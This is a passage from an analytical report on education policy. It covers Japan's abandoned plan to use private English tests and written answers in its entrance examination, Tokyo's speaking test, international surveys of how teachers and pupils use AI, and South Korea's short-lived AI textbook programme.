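These problems were known in advance. The education ministry later traced 14 issues through the years of meetings (文部科学省, 2020). Members of one council raised the cost to families in May 2014, and in February 2017 others asked whether the test organisations could handle so many candidates. In September 2019 schools were still complaining about fees and doubting that there would be enough test centres.

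Supporters thought critics exaggerated the unfairness. 日本私立中学高等学校連合会, a federation of private schools, pointed out in *「大学入学共通テスト」における英語４技能試験について（要望）* (2019) that only about half of high school pupils take the Common Test, and that they choose to do so. The federation did not think access would be much worse than under the old Center Test. But pupils who want to enter a national university have little choice about taking the Common Test, so calling it voluntary doesn't remove the problem.

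### Comparing seven tests

Universities needed a way to compare a GTEC result with one from TOEFL. The ministry chose the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for people who have mastered a language. A table would convert scores from each test into a CEFR level, and universities would receive both the score and the level.

The CEFR describes what people can do in a language and was not designed to rank candidates who have taken different tests. The tests also had different purposes. TOEFL and IELTS are mainly for students applying to universities that teach in English, while GTEC is aimed at Japanese schools.

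Suppose a pupil is on the border between A2 and B1. If one organisation sets the boundary slightly lower than the others, the pupil gets B1 from that test and A2 from the rest. A university that gave extra marks for B1 would then reward the choice of test. The rules required each organisation to publish the research behind its conversion and to keep checking it, but organisations competing for candidates would then supply the evidence about their own tests. *The Ill-Considered Reform of Japanese University Entrance Exams* (2018) cites reports that rival organisations had already begun to inflate scores.

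If about 70% of candidates were at A1, a university using only the CEFR level would also have been unable to distinguish among them. Using the detailed scores instead would have brought back the problem of comparing different tests.

### Finding people to mark the answers

A machine can mark 500,000 multiple-choice papers quickly, but in 2019 speaking and writing tests needed trained people to mark them. In the Diet debate, an opposition member asked who would mark the speaking tests, which countries they would come from, and whether they would reward grammar or fluency. An official replied that the testing organisations used native speakers they had trained. The member thought candidates would find this very worrying.

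The written-answer questions failed mainly because of marking. Fees and comparing tests were not a problem, because every candidate would take the same paper. The National Center hired a company to do much of the marking in about two weeks in January, but the company could not finish choosing its markers until shortly before the examination, so schools had to trust the marking without knowing who would do it.

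In a 2018 trial, the Center had to correct about 0.3% of the marks in Japanese. At that rate, 500,000 answers to one question would produce about 1,500 corrections. The Center did not think it could eliminate mistakes. Careful marking would also have delayed results by about a week, which would have left private universities less time for admissions.

Candidates decide where to apply before they know their official Common Test results, so they rely on their own estimates of their scores. In the trial, about 30% of candidates' own marks in Japanese differed from the official ones. *大学入学共通テストにおける記述式試験の導入及び民間英語試験の活用の中止等について（メモ）*, a memo by the opposition party 国民民主党, warned that candidates might apply to less selective universities in case they had overestimated their marks.

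The Center planned to set strict conditions on each answer, which can make marking more reliable. But stricter conditions also make a question a weaker test of a candidate's ability to develop an argument. Critics doubted that such questions were worth the cost when multiple-choice questions could test some of the same skills.

The panel concluded that the Common Test could not include speaking or writing without a great advance in technology or public acceptance of the difficulties. AI may since have supplied some of that advance. A suggestion in the panel's survey of universities, to develop AI marking, is much more realistic now than it was in 2020. But candidates would still have trouble predicting their essay marks, and families would still need to trust the marker, whether human or AI.

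### Commercial interests and weak control

Some organisations that ran the English tests also sold preparation books for them. The company hired to mark the written answers belonged to a group that sold study guides. The National Center wrote secrecy clauses into the marking contract and planned to keep the questions from the markers until the examination. These measures might have prevented leaks, but they could not remove the suspicion that companies would profit from a change they had helped to design.

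People from the testing industry had taken part in the government's discussions. In the Diet committee, an opposition member noted that someone with an interest in a test organisation had chaired the body that set the conditions for taking part, but did not treat this alone as reason to reject the plan. The industry's involvement was harder to defend because the group that designed much of the 2017 plan had met in private for about a year.

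The ministry also had little power over the companies its plan depended on. They took part by agreement, so neither the ministry nor the National Center could order them to open more test centres or lower their fees. An organisation that already sold tests to schools and adults had no strong reason to run a centre at a loss on a remote island. When schools complained, the ministry could only pass on their requests or look for public money to pay for travel.

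### Universities that could opt out

Universities decide whom they admit, and the 2017 plan let each one choose how to use the private tests. By the end of October 2019, only about 70% had announced whether they would use the new system. Pupils in their second year of high school were about to choose a test without knowing which results their universities would want.

The national universities' joint policy was supposed to reduce this uncertainty. After the ministry postponed the system, 国立大学協会 (2019) suspended the policy and let each university decide. According to University Journal Online, 78 of about 80 national universities had planned to use private tests, but 65 now dropped them for general admissions. Some may have done so because they would have had to collect the results themselves. Even so, the speed of the change suggests that many had planned to use the tests because the ministry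 wanted them to.

The education ministry's panel later surveyed every university faculty about ways of testing speaking and writing. Only 31.9% favoured using private tests within the Common Test, but 45.2% favoured them in a university's own general examinations, 57.9% in admissions by recommendation or wider assessment, and 69.3% for students who had already entered university. Support was evidently higher for uses that had less effect on the main competition for places.

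Universities felt much the same about written answers. Only 7.8% of national and public university faculties wanted them in the Common Test, while 77.9% wanted more of them in universities' own examinations. Nearly all of these universities already set written questions of some kind, so they had little to gain from simpler ones in a national test.

The opponents of private tests could not agree on an alternative, which made the plan much easier to stop than to replace. Satoshi Hagiwara, the head of the principals' association, gave his personal view that if universities needed a national test of all four skills, the National Center should run it (萩原, 2020, *大学入試のあり方に関する検討会議 意見発表 資料*). A committee of the Science Council of Japan wanted to leave speaking and writing to each university, according to 客観日本's *英語の『書く』『話す』試験中止を 日本学術会議が大学入学共通テストで提言* (2020). Among university faculties, 33.4% supported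 adding these skills to the Common Test itself.

### What reformers and critics expected from the test

Reformers had good reason to think that examinations neglected speaking. Japan's national curriculum has called for all four skills (reading, listening, writing and speaking) since the 1950s. In a 2017 survey of final-year high school pupils, about a third had reached at least A2 in reading and in listening, but only 19.7% had reached it in writing and 12.9% in speaking. Universities tested reading in 95.2% of their own English examinations for general admission in 2020, but speaking in only 0.2%.

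A teacher who spent half of every lesson on conversation would therefore have spent that time on a skill that almost no university tested. A Japan Times editorial warned that postponing the tests would delay the reform of English teaching, and that Japan was already behind other countries in speaking and writing. Most opponents agreed that pupils should learn to speak English. The principals' association supported teaching all four skills and did not object to universities using private tests outside the Common Test.

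Critics doubted that a speaking test would produce better speakers. In the interview *Time to Change Course on Education Reform*, Takayasu Nakamura, a sociologist of education at the University of Tokyo, said he expected cram schools and publishers to start selling tips for each test. He also said that schools did not have enough teachers to carry out the government's plans. Masahiko Abe, a professor of English at the same university, told Times Higher Education that improving pupils' skills meant changing the classroom (*Fresh blow as Japan struggles to improve English fluency*, 2021).

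Washback research partly supports both sides. Tests affect what teachers cover more reliably than how they teach, so a speaking test would probably have made schools spend more time on speaking, including some on memorised answers. But even drilled pupils would have spoken more English than in the lessons most pupils were getting, where they hardly spoke it. Critics tended to compare the reform with good teaching instead of with those lessons.

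### Changes that Japan did make

Japan added a different English skill, listening, to its national examination without much trouble. A 2003 government plan called for the test, and candidates first took it as part of the Center Test in January 2006. They all heard the same recording through individual players and answered multiple-choice questions, so the Center could mark the test by machine. Universities mostly relied on the Center to test listening, and in 2020 only 2.2% of their own English examinations for general admission included it.

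Informatics, which covers programming, data and information systems, has been compulsory in high schools since April 2022 and entered the Common Test in January 2025. An early draft plan for the new examination, *「大学入学希望者学力評価テスト（仮称）」の主な論点整理（検討・たたき台）*, had suggested considering its inclusion. The ministry confirmed this in July 2021, in the notice that it was cancelling the English plan. The first candidates under the new curriculum had therefore studied informatics before they were tested on it, although some schools still lacked qualified teachers.

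| Change to the national examination | Announced | Actual or planned start | Who takes the same test | Marking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English listening | 2003 | January 2006 | All English candidates | Machine | Introduced |
| Private English tests | July 2017 | April 2020 | Only those choosing the same test | Each test organisation | Withdrawn |
| Written answers in Japanese and mathematics | July 2017 | January 2021 | All candidates in the subject | People hired by a company | Withdrawn |
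| Informatics | July 2021 | January 2025 | All candidates in the subject | Machine | Introduced |

The results differed because the ministry already knew how to run and mark an Informatics paper when it announced one, whereas it set a date for the private tests and written answers and then looked for solutions. The amount of notice does not explain the difference, since written answers and Informatics both had three and a half years. One complaint collected by the panel, in 文部科学省 (2021), was that choosing 2020 instead of waiting for the new curriculum had left too little time for debate.

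Universities have also used private tests successfully under their own policies. The number using them in some form of admissions rose from 337 in 2017 to 412 in 2021, according to 旺文社 教育情報センター's *外部検定利用入試 2021年は増加！* (2021). The increase paused in 2020, the year before the planned reform, and resumed after the reform had failed. Among private universities, 59.8% still planned to use the tests for 2021 entry, according to 日本私立大学協会's *「大学入試における英語民間試験の活用」について* (2020).

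Counting the universities that accept private tests overstates how widely the tests are used. In 2020 only 14.5% of new students at national universities, and 19.8% at private ones, entered through a route that used them. A university can offer such a route for a few places and let other applicants take its ordinary English paper. This avoids most arguments about fairness, but it gives schools less reason to teach every pupil to speak. A few universities have gone further. Tokyo University of Foreign Studies, for example, developed a speaking test with the British Council and used it in its main entrance examination.

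### Tokyo's speaking test

Tokyo introduced a compulsory speaking test soon after the national plan failed. The English Speaking Achievement Test for Junior High School Students (ESAT-J), held on 27 November 2022, was the first to count towards admission to the city's public high schools, for pupils entering in April 2023. Pupils speak into a headset connected to a tablet, and trained people mark the recordings. The test is worth up to 20 of the 1,020 points used for admission.

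The test caused many of the same arguments as the national plan. Benesse, the education company that sells GTEC, ran it at first, and opponents objected because the company also sold teaching materials. Some pupils said they could hear other candidates' answers. Parents, academics and members of the city assembly tried to stop the results from counting, and some residents went to court. The test continued despite this opposition, and the British Council took over from Benesse in 2024.

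A more technical dispute concerned pupils who could not take ESAT-J. The education board gave them an estimated mark based on the speaking results of applicants with similar marks in the written English examination. A pupil who did not take the speaking test could therefore finish ahead of one with the same written mark who took it and did badly. The speaking test was worth only 20 points, so this would rarely affect admission, but it could decide borderline cases.

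Tokyo's ESAT-J went ahead with a similar company involved and despite similar objections, so it is hard to argue that commercial involvement or the difficulty of marking speech was enough to defeat the national reform. However, Tokyo gave all its pupils one free test and had tens of thousands of recordings to mark instead of half a million. The city also controlled admission to the schools that would use the results, so it did not have to persuade hundreds of universities to take part.

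ESAT-J's effect on teaching and learning is still uncertain. Higher speaking scores would not prove that lessons had improved, because scores can also rise as pupils and teachers get used to the test's format. Researchers would need to observe lessons from before and after the test was introduced, and preferably compare Tokyo with prefectures that had no such test.

### How fast a government can change an examination

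The ministry usually announces changes to examined subjects at least two years in advance, and the policy decisions behind them about a year earlier. Introducing the listening test also took roughly three years, and the first SAT to allow calculators came three and a half years after the decision to allow them. An authority that already knows how to run and mark a new paper can probably introduce it in three or four years.

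When a government does not know how to carry out a reform, a political decision may not shorten the delay at all. Twelve years after the 2014 recommendations, the Common Test still does not assess speaking. The ministry left speaking tests to universities in 2021, so there is no date for adding them. The 2026 curriculum revision gives the government another chance to plan lessons and examinations together, as it did with Informatics.

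Machine-marked questions about AI, such as one where candidates find the error in a chatbot's printed answer, would resemble Informatics much more than the English reform. Essays or interviews meant to show what candidates can do without AI would be much more like the changes that failed, unless families came to accept AI marking or an authority started small, as Tokyo did.

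## Surveys: how far AI is used in schools and how far schools have adapted

Schools can respond to AI even if entrance examinations stay the same. Teachers can plan lessons with a chatbot, and schools can train staff or write rules for pupils. But if entrance examinations are the main cause of delay, schools in countries without them should be well ahead. Surveys from 2024 to 2026 allow a rough check of this, starting with the United States.

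### Widespread use but little integration in American schools

For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed principals of American primary and secondary schools between December 2025 and February 2026. They contacted about 73,000 principals and had a final sample of 1,254, of whom 1,085 ran public schools and 143 ran private ones.

Only 6% of principals said that teachers at their school had been using generative AI by June 2022, compared with about 20% for June 2023 and 90% for June 2025. Principals answered from memory, and ChatGPT had not been released by June 2022, so some of the 6% probably had their dates wrong. The 90% is a share of schools, not of teachers. Principals' estimates of how many of their teachers used AI for particular tasks were much lower, averaging 40% for administration and 37% for lesson planning.

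Schools had done less to adapt. By June 2025, 64% had given staff some training in generative AI. At the time of the survey, 58% had no written policy on it and 76% had no contract for an AI tutoring service. Most principals (88%) said that AI never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching. This figure may understate how much lessons have changed, because a teacher can change a lesson a good deal and still teach everyone together, for example by having the class criticise a chatbot's essay.

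No national examination was slowing AI adaptation at these schools, yet fewer than half had a written AI policy about three years after chatbots could write an ordinary school essay. Some of the delay in Japan or South Korea would therefore probably exist even without entrance examinations.

Campos and Singleton explain the pattern with a model of what a school gains from AI. In simplified form, the school's payoff is:

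V = A × (Λ + B − C)

A is 1 if the school adopts AI and 0 if it does not. Λ is the stand-alone value of AI, such as the time a teacher saves on a worksheet. B is the further benefit of integrating AI through training, rules and new lesson routines, and C is the cost of doing so. B and C are both zero if a school does nothing to integrate AI, so such a school gains by adopting it whenever Λ is positive. A school takes a step towards integration only if the step adds more to B than to C.

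Suppose the time teachers save by using AI is worth 5 to a school, and a training course would add a benefit of 3 but cost 4. The school gets 5 without the course and 4 with it, so it skips the course. If a better chatbot raises the benefit of the course to 6, the school gets 7 with the course, so it pays for it. The model assumes that integration becomes more worthwhile as AI improves, which implies that the gap between use and integration should eventually narrow.

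The model does not include examinations, but they would affect how much a school gains from some uses of AI. If parents judge a school by its examination results, a course on checking a chatbot's work has little benefit unless the examination tests that skill, and a better chatbot will not change this much. Saving an hour on worksheets is worth as much as it is in any other school. A course on using AI to prepare pupils for the examination might be worth more. Based on the model, we would therefore expect examination-bound systems to use AI about as much as other systems do, but to integrate it mainly where it raises marks.

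### Which American schools integrate AI

Campos and Singleton also combined seven measures, including policy, training and encouragement of pupils' use, into an index of integration. Schools whose principals believed that AI had improved learning scored about half a standard deviation higher. This may be partly because integrating AI gives principals more reason to believe in it. The obstacles that principals named, such as cost, pupils' misuse and teachers' lack of skills, hardly predicted a school's score.

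Schools with more freedom scored lower on AI integration. Charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves, scored 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations below traditional public schools, and private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 below. Public schools with poorer pupils also scored lower, and district size accounted for about a third of that difference. A small district has to do the same work as a large one to write a policy and organise training, but for fewer schools. If size helps for this reason, a national ministry might spread integration faster than thousands of separate districts, if it wanted to.

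The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. Only 1.3% of principals answered without a guaranteed payment. Campos and Singleton therefore offered randomly chosen groups $5, $10 or $20, which raised the rate to between 1.8% and 1.9%. If the principals who answer without a guaranteed payment were unusual, the results should change as payment brings in more reluctant ones, but the differences between types of school stayed about the same.

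This helps check those differences, but not the 90% figure. Even though they were offered payment, about 98% of principals did not answer, and those with no AI in their schools may have been especially likely to ignore the invitation. The contrast between use and integration is probably more reliable than either number, since principals who answer a survey about AI because they like it would tend to overstate both.

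### Teachers in 55 education systems

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveys teachers about their work through the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). For the 2024 round, it randomly selected about 200 schools in each country and gave questionnaires to the head and 20 teachers at each school (OECD, 2025). About 280,000 educators from 55 education systems took part (OECD, *Results from TALIS 2024*). The figures below are for lower secondary teachers, whose pupils are mostly between 11 and 16.

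| Education system | Examination-bound? | Teachers who had used AI in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | About 75% |
| United Arab Emirates | Mixed | About 75% |
| New Zealand | No | 69% |
| Shanghai | Yes | 53% |
| South Korea | Yes | 43% |
| OECD average | – | 36% |
| Japan | Yes, for selective universities | 17% |
| France | Mixed | 14% |

The middle column is a rough judgement. In Singapore, national examinations determine which secondary school a pupil attends and where they go next. In France, competitive examinations control entry to the most prestigious colleges but not to most university courses. Many schools in the United Arab Emirates follow foreign curricula.

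According to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, 68% of teachers who used AI did so to learn about or summarise a topic, and 64% to plan lessons. Only 26% used it to assess or mark pupils' work. This is much like the pattern in the United States, where teachers use AI for tasks that don't require schools to change how they work.

The OECD's definition of AI includes speech recognition and software that analyses pupils' results, so a teacher could count as a user without using a chatbot. American principals were asked only about generative AI. The OECD figures are also self-reported, and the OECD warns that culture can affect how teachers answer. For example, a teacher in Japan who has tried a chatbot twice may answer "no", while a teacher in Dubai with the same experience may answer "yes".

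The data are also old by the standards of AI. Shanghai finished collecting its answers in April 2024, according to Shanghai Normal University's *SHNU International and Comparative Education Research Institute Releases Shanghai TALIS Survey* (2025). Chatbots were much weaker then, and teachers had less reason to trust them.

Chinese data suggest how much has changed since. *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* (Zou, 2026) reports on an assessment of 530,000 school teachers in 19 of China's provincial-level regions. Only 3.41% had never used AI tools, and 14.77% used them every day. The remaining teachers, more than four in five, may have used AI only once or as often as several times a week. Part of the difference from Shanghai's 53% may arise because this assessment counted any past use, not just use in the past year, and because teachers may not want to seem backward in an assessment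 of their digital skills. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially as Shanghai is one of China's richest cities.

### Pupils' use and lessons about AI

Newer figures for pupils come from the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. The 2025 round, published in September 2026, covered more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies. The OECD also asked how often they used chatbots to summarise a text, research a new topic, draft written work or help them learn.

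OECD's *Student school life and beyond* found that, on average across OECD countries, 14% of pupils never or almost never used a chatbot for any of these purposes. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reported that the share was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam. In OECD countries, 46% of pupils used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

Using AI to draft written work is closer to having it do the task. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pupils did this at least weekly in Singapore, Macao, Thailand and six other places, and 52% in Vietnam. Vietnam's universities rely heavily on a national examination at the end of school, so many of these pupils will eventually have to write without help. At 15, they are perhaps too far from the examination for it to discourage them from using AI this way.

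Age matters in interpreting Japan's results too, because pupils there take PISA just after starting high school, more than two years before the Common Test. They also spend an average of 0.4 hours a day at school on digital devices for leisure, the lowest figure in the survey. Their low use of chatbots may therefore reflect their general habits with technology as much as examinations.

American pupils have taken up chatbots quickly. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2026, 54% of those aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Pew had reported 26% in 2024 and 13% in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. Those earlier figures covered ChatGPT alone, so some of the latest increase comes from the broader question.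 Only 10% of pupils in the new survey relied on chatbots for most or all of their schoolwork.

The Pew and OECD figures are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions of different age groups, and the OECD advises particular caution with the American questionnaire answers in PISA. Almost 40% of Japanese pupils rarely or never use chatbots, so about 60% use them at least occasionally, but this does not establish that use is more common in Japan than in the United States, where the figure is 54%. Comparisons within PISA are safer, and there Japan is clearly well behind most other countries.

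PISA also gives some idea of how far lessons have changed. Across OECD countries, about six in ten pupils said that teachers had asked them to judge the quality of information produced by AI, and about a third of all pupils said that teachers did so often or very often. This is more integration than one might expect from the American survey, though a pupil could say "yes" after a brief warning not to trust everything a chatbot writes.

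On average across OECD countries, school heads reported that their schools were less prepared for digital learning in 2025 than in 2022, and in many countries they rated teachers' skills lower. The OECD suggests that generative AI may be part of the reason, because it gives teachers more to learn. If the technology changed faster than training did, schools may have become less prepared even where their teachers gained skills.

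### Do examination-bound systems lag?

Teachers in the four examination-bound systems in the table use AI more, on average, than teachers across the OECD (47% compared with 36%), and three of the four systems are above the OECD average. Four systems are too few to establish that examinations encourage AI use. But the 58-point difference between Singapore and Japan is far larger than the 11-point difference between the group and the OECD, so something other than entrance examinations evidently has a greater effect on teachers' use of AI.

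Pupils' use of AI also varies. It is high in Singapore, Macao and Vietnam but low in Japan and Taiwan, although examinations are important in all five.

The OECD attributes some of these differences to government policy. Singapore has had a national AI strategy since 2019, and its education ministry has gradually added AI to the online platform that schools use. One tool recommends work to pupils based on their earlier answers, another gives immediate feedback on short written answers, and a third helps teachers analyse what pupils wrote. Teachers also use commercial tools such as ChatGPT, according to Stomp's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers*. But under the OECD's broad definition, a teacher who used only the ministry's tools would count as an AI user, so the ministry could raise the figure directly by supplying those tools.

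But a policy is not always necessary or sufficient for widespread AI use. New Zealand's teachers were the third most likely to use AI. Yet the country published a national AI strategy only in 2025, later than any other OECD member, and the strategy does not cover education, according to School News. Taiwan has had a large digital learning policy since 2021, but its pupils use AI relatively little. The OECD acknowledges Taiwan as an exception.

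Training does not explain the differences in AI use between countries. Among teachers who had not used AI, 76% in South Korea and 75% across the OECD said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it, even though South Korean teachers used AI more. Support for new teachers does not explain the differences either. In Singapore, 42% of novice teachers had a mentor, compared with an OECD average of 26%, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025). The share in South Korea was 12%.

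Japan's teachers are also neither too old nor too unfamiliar with technology to use AI. The OECD reports that their average age is 42, the same as in South Korea and three years below the OECD average, and that 22% are under 30, more than twice the OECD share. At least 40% worked in schools that had recently taught some lessons online or in hybrid form, compared with only 4% in South Korea, where more teachers used AI.

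Japan stands out most in these data for how many of its teachers feel overwhelmed by new technology. More than half of the Japanese teachers who had not used AI said they felt overwhelmed by having to bring new technologies into their teaching, compared with a third across the OECD. Because so few Japanese teachers had used AI, these overwhelmed non-users make up more than 40% of all Japanese teachers, about twice the OECD share. Long working hours and pressure to cover everything on the examinations may contribute, but the survey cannot separate their effects.

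Neither TALIS nor PISA is a good measure of how far AI has changed what schools teach. These comparisons are therefore also a poor test of the arguments about washback and signalling, which predict that what schools teach will change slowly, not that teachers will avoid AI. A teacher who uses a chatbot to write practice questions for an entrance examination counts as an AI user, but may be teaching the examined material even more closely than before.

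Comparing teachers within one country would remove many of the other differences between countries. If examinations discouraged AI use, teachers should use it less as university entrance gets closer. The OECD surveyed lower and upper secondary teachers in a few school systems. In half of them, upper secondary teachers used AI more, with the gap reaching 13 percentage points in Slovenia, and in the rest the two groups did not differ. But the largest gaps were in Slovenia and Flemish Belgium, where entrance examinations influence schools much less than in East Asia. The same comparison within Japan or South Korea would be a much better test, especially if researchers also asked what teachers used AI for.

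## Teachers' work and South Korea's AI textbooks

Japan's teachers use AI much less than teachers in most other countries, and their working week may explain this at least as well as examinations do. Nippon.com's *Japan's Teachers Work Longest Hours in OECD* reports that full-time junior high school teachers in Japan work 55.1 hours a week according to TALIS 2024, down about four hours from the previous survey. They spend less of that time teaching than their colleagues abroad.

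| Weekly hours of junior high school teachers | Japan | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom teaching | 17.8 | 22.7 |
| Lesson preparation | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Extracurricular activities | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Paperwork and other administration | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| All work, including tasks not listed | 55.1 | 41.0 |

### Long hours and the time to learn

Chatbots are good at paperwork, so teachers with a lot of it should want them. A relatively high proportion of Japanese teachers thought AI could automate administrative tasks, but few had used it.

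Teachers have to spend time learning to use AI before it saves them any. In Estonia, which has a national programme for AI in schools, 723 teachers estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a summary of a report by OpenAI. OpenAI sells the chatbot and the figure relies on the teachers' own guesses, so the true saving may be lower. If the figure is right, and a teacher needs, say, 18 hours to learn to use AI this well, the teacher would recover that time in ten weeks.

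Spending three extra hours a week for six weeks to save time later is worthwhile for teachers who can manage it. A teacher on a 41-hour week could find those hours. A Japanese teacher would have to work 58 hours a week to do the same, and the school might then fill the saved time with another club to supervise. A school could free up the hours by cancelling meetings for a term, which a teacher can't do alone.

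Class size also has mixed effects. Pupils in a large class wait longer for help, which makes an AI tutor more valuable, but their teacher has more screens to watch. Job security may matter less than people expect, because teachers who cannot easily lose their jobs have little reason to fear AI and little to gain from mastering it. A union with bargaining rights can delay a new tool until the employer pays for training time, though more teachers may end up using it.

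Who chooses the materials also affects how quickly AI spreads. Any teacher can plan a lesson with a chatbot, but in South Korea a new textbook must pass a council of subject teachers and a school committee before the principal confirms it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide* (2025). South Korea's government tried to bypass this slow process by making AI textbooks compulsory everywhere.

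### A textbook for every classroom

South Korea's education ministry published its plan, *디지털 기반 교육혁신 방안* (교육부, 2023), in February 2023. The ministry promised teaching matched to each pupil's ability and pace. The AI textbooks would be software that adjusted the difficulty of exercises and showed teachers how each pupil was doing. The ministry also hoped the textbooks would make families less dependent on hagwons, the private cram schools that most South Korean pupils attend.

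The first books, for March 2025, covered mathematics, English and informatics in the third and fourth years of primary school and the first years of middle and high school. The ministry set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers and promised 1,200 "digital tutors" for schools, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*. The news site Rest of World reported that the government eventually spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) on the programme, including equipment and training, and that publishers invested about 800 billion won.

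Subscriptions would have cost still more, with the ministry's estimates rising from 336 billion won for 2025 to 1.07 trillion for 2028. The ministry expected regional education offices to pay for them from their general grants but did not consult the offices first, as South Korea's state auditors later found (The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* (2025)).

Resistance grew during 2024. Regional superintendents, the elected heads of the education offices, asked for changes, and in November the ministry dropped the planned books for Korean language and home economics and delayed those for science and social studies until 2027. In December the opposition-controlled National Assembly passed a bill to remove the books' textbook status. The acting president vetoed it, but in January 2025 the ministry gave up compulsory adoption and let each school decide for a year whether to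 use the books.

Schools began using the AI textbooks in March. On 4 August, two months after Lee Jae-myung became president, the Assembly passed a new version of the bill. The bill limited textbooks to printed books and e-books and excluded "learning support software using intelligent information technology", as Choi (2025) reported in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*.

The change of status mattered mainly because governments pay for textbooks, while schools have to buy other materials themselves. Publishers said that subsidies had covered about half the cost and that the yearly fee for one book could double to nearly 100,000 won. One publisher expected at most 3% of schools to continue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* (2025). But 2,095 schools, or 19%, signed up for the second semester, about half as many as in the first. Some had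 already secured their budgets for that semester, so the share of schools that would pay for the books themselves may be lower than 19%.

In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed two publishers' suit against the ministry's decision to make AI textbooks voluntary, and the publishers were considering an appeal, according to 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하* (2026). By November several publishers had cut their development staff. 박 reported that Visang Education had spent 37.3% less on research in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, although its sales and profits had grown. The ministry had published no new plan for the industry since September 2023. Its newest AI programme does not cover schools. From March 2027 the programme will give university students free access to paid chatbots, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services*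 (2026).

### Adoption without use

The usual figure for the programme's reach is the 37% of schools that adopted the books in the first semester. Other ways of counting give very different results.

| Measure of adoption in 2025 | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schools whose committees had approved the books | By 14 February | 17.2% |
| Schools that had chosen the books or planned to | By 17 February | 32.3% |
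| Schools that adopted them in the first semester | March to July | 37% |
| Pupils at adopting schools who used them on more than ten days | March to May | 8.1% |
| Schools that adopted them in the second semester | From September | 19% |

The auditors counted log-ins over three months, so a pupil who opened a book once a week would have passed the ten-day mark. Only 8.1% of pupils in adopting schools did, and 60% never logged in. If those schools were of average size, about 3% of all the pupils the ministry intended the books for were using them regularly.

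The auditors also surveyed 513 mathematics and English teachers at these schools in July 2025. Only 14.5% were still using the books, and the rest had stopped or had never started. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that the books were digital copies of the paper ones with no great benefit.

South Korea came close to buying integration without getting use, the reverse of the American pattern.

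### Why the books failed

Without the election, the books might well have kept their legal status, since Lee had promised to end the policy. But the change of government, which many people blame, cannot explain why most teachers who had the books saw so little benefit in them. The auditors' log-in figures stop at the end of May, before Lee took office, although some teachers may have ignored the books because they expected them to disappear.

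The rushed schedule is a stronger explanation. Kang Kyung-sook, an opposition lawmaker, told the Assembly that a printed textbook takes 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for use. The AI textbooks got 12 months for development and three for each of the other stages. Publishers began work in August 2023 but did not receive key technical standards until December, so some had to redesign their systems. The ministry planned a two-week trial just before the launch, for schools that had already chosen their books (The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education* (2025)).

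Ko Ho-dam, a high school pupil on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems with the AI textbooks had delayed all his classes and that the lessons were not tailored to his level. Lee Hyun-joon, who teaches high school mathematics, found the books' quality poor and had trouble monitoring pupils' progress. Kim Cha-myung, a primary school teacher, liked the books because they saved him time and helped struggling pupils. He thought the programme had failed only because the government rushed it.

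Teachers' lack of training was also a problem, but its importance is harder to judge. In December 2024, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers surveyed by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union (KTU) called the training insufficient, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. The union was campaigning against the books, and teachers who agreed with it were probably more likely to answer. Still, few surveys produce such a lopsided result.

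Better training would not have been enough if the books had little to offer. *초등교사의 AI 디지털 교과서 사용의도에 미치는 요인에 관한 연구*, a study by 최 and 김 of primary school teachers in and around Seoul, found that the expected benefit of the books influenced teachers' willingness to use them more than ease of use, support or other people's opinions did. The auditors' survey is consistent with this finding.

In the publishers' own survey, more than 75% of active users found the books useful, compared with fewer than half of teachers who had not used them (Choi Hye-rim, 2025, *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"*). The publishers concluded that critics were judging something they had not tried. However, teachers who tried the books and disliked them would mostly have stopped using them, and so would not have counted as active users.

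Parents had different worries. In May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition against the books, citing the harm done by smart devices and asking for research on children's whole development. Others worried about data. A presentation published by Open Net Korea (2024), a digital rights group, described the AI textbook as a system for collecting and using a wide range of data about pupils. The publishers replied that they stored no personal data and that pupils were already attached to their devices. These objections helped end compulsory adoption, but they hardly explain why teachers at schools that chose the books left them unopened.

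Japan has had similar trouble with much simpler technology and no political fight on this scale. Its 2024 budget paid for digital English textbooks for all pupils from the fifth year of primary school to the end of junior high. But a report that March had found that only 18% of teachers used them in every lesson, according to Japan's finance ministry (財務省). Every lesson is a demanding standard, but the ministry's explanation is plausible: teachers had both versions and kept to the paper books they knew. The Korea Times' *Concerns grow over AI textbooks as digital dependence increases among students* (2024) reported that South Korean teachers were also supposed to use paper and AI versions together.

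### Daegu and Sejong

Adoption varied widely by region. In Daegu, 98% of schools chose an AI textbook for at least one subject or planned to. Daegu is a conservative city where Yoon Suk Yeol, the president who championed the books, had won 75% of the vote. The rate was far lower in more liberal regions, at 8% in Sejong, 9% in South Jeolla and 12% in Gwangju.

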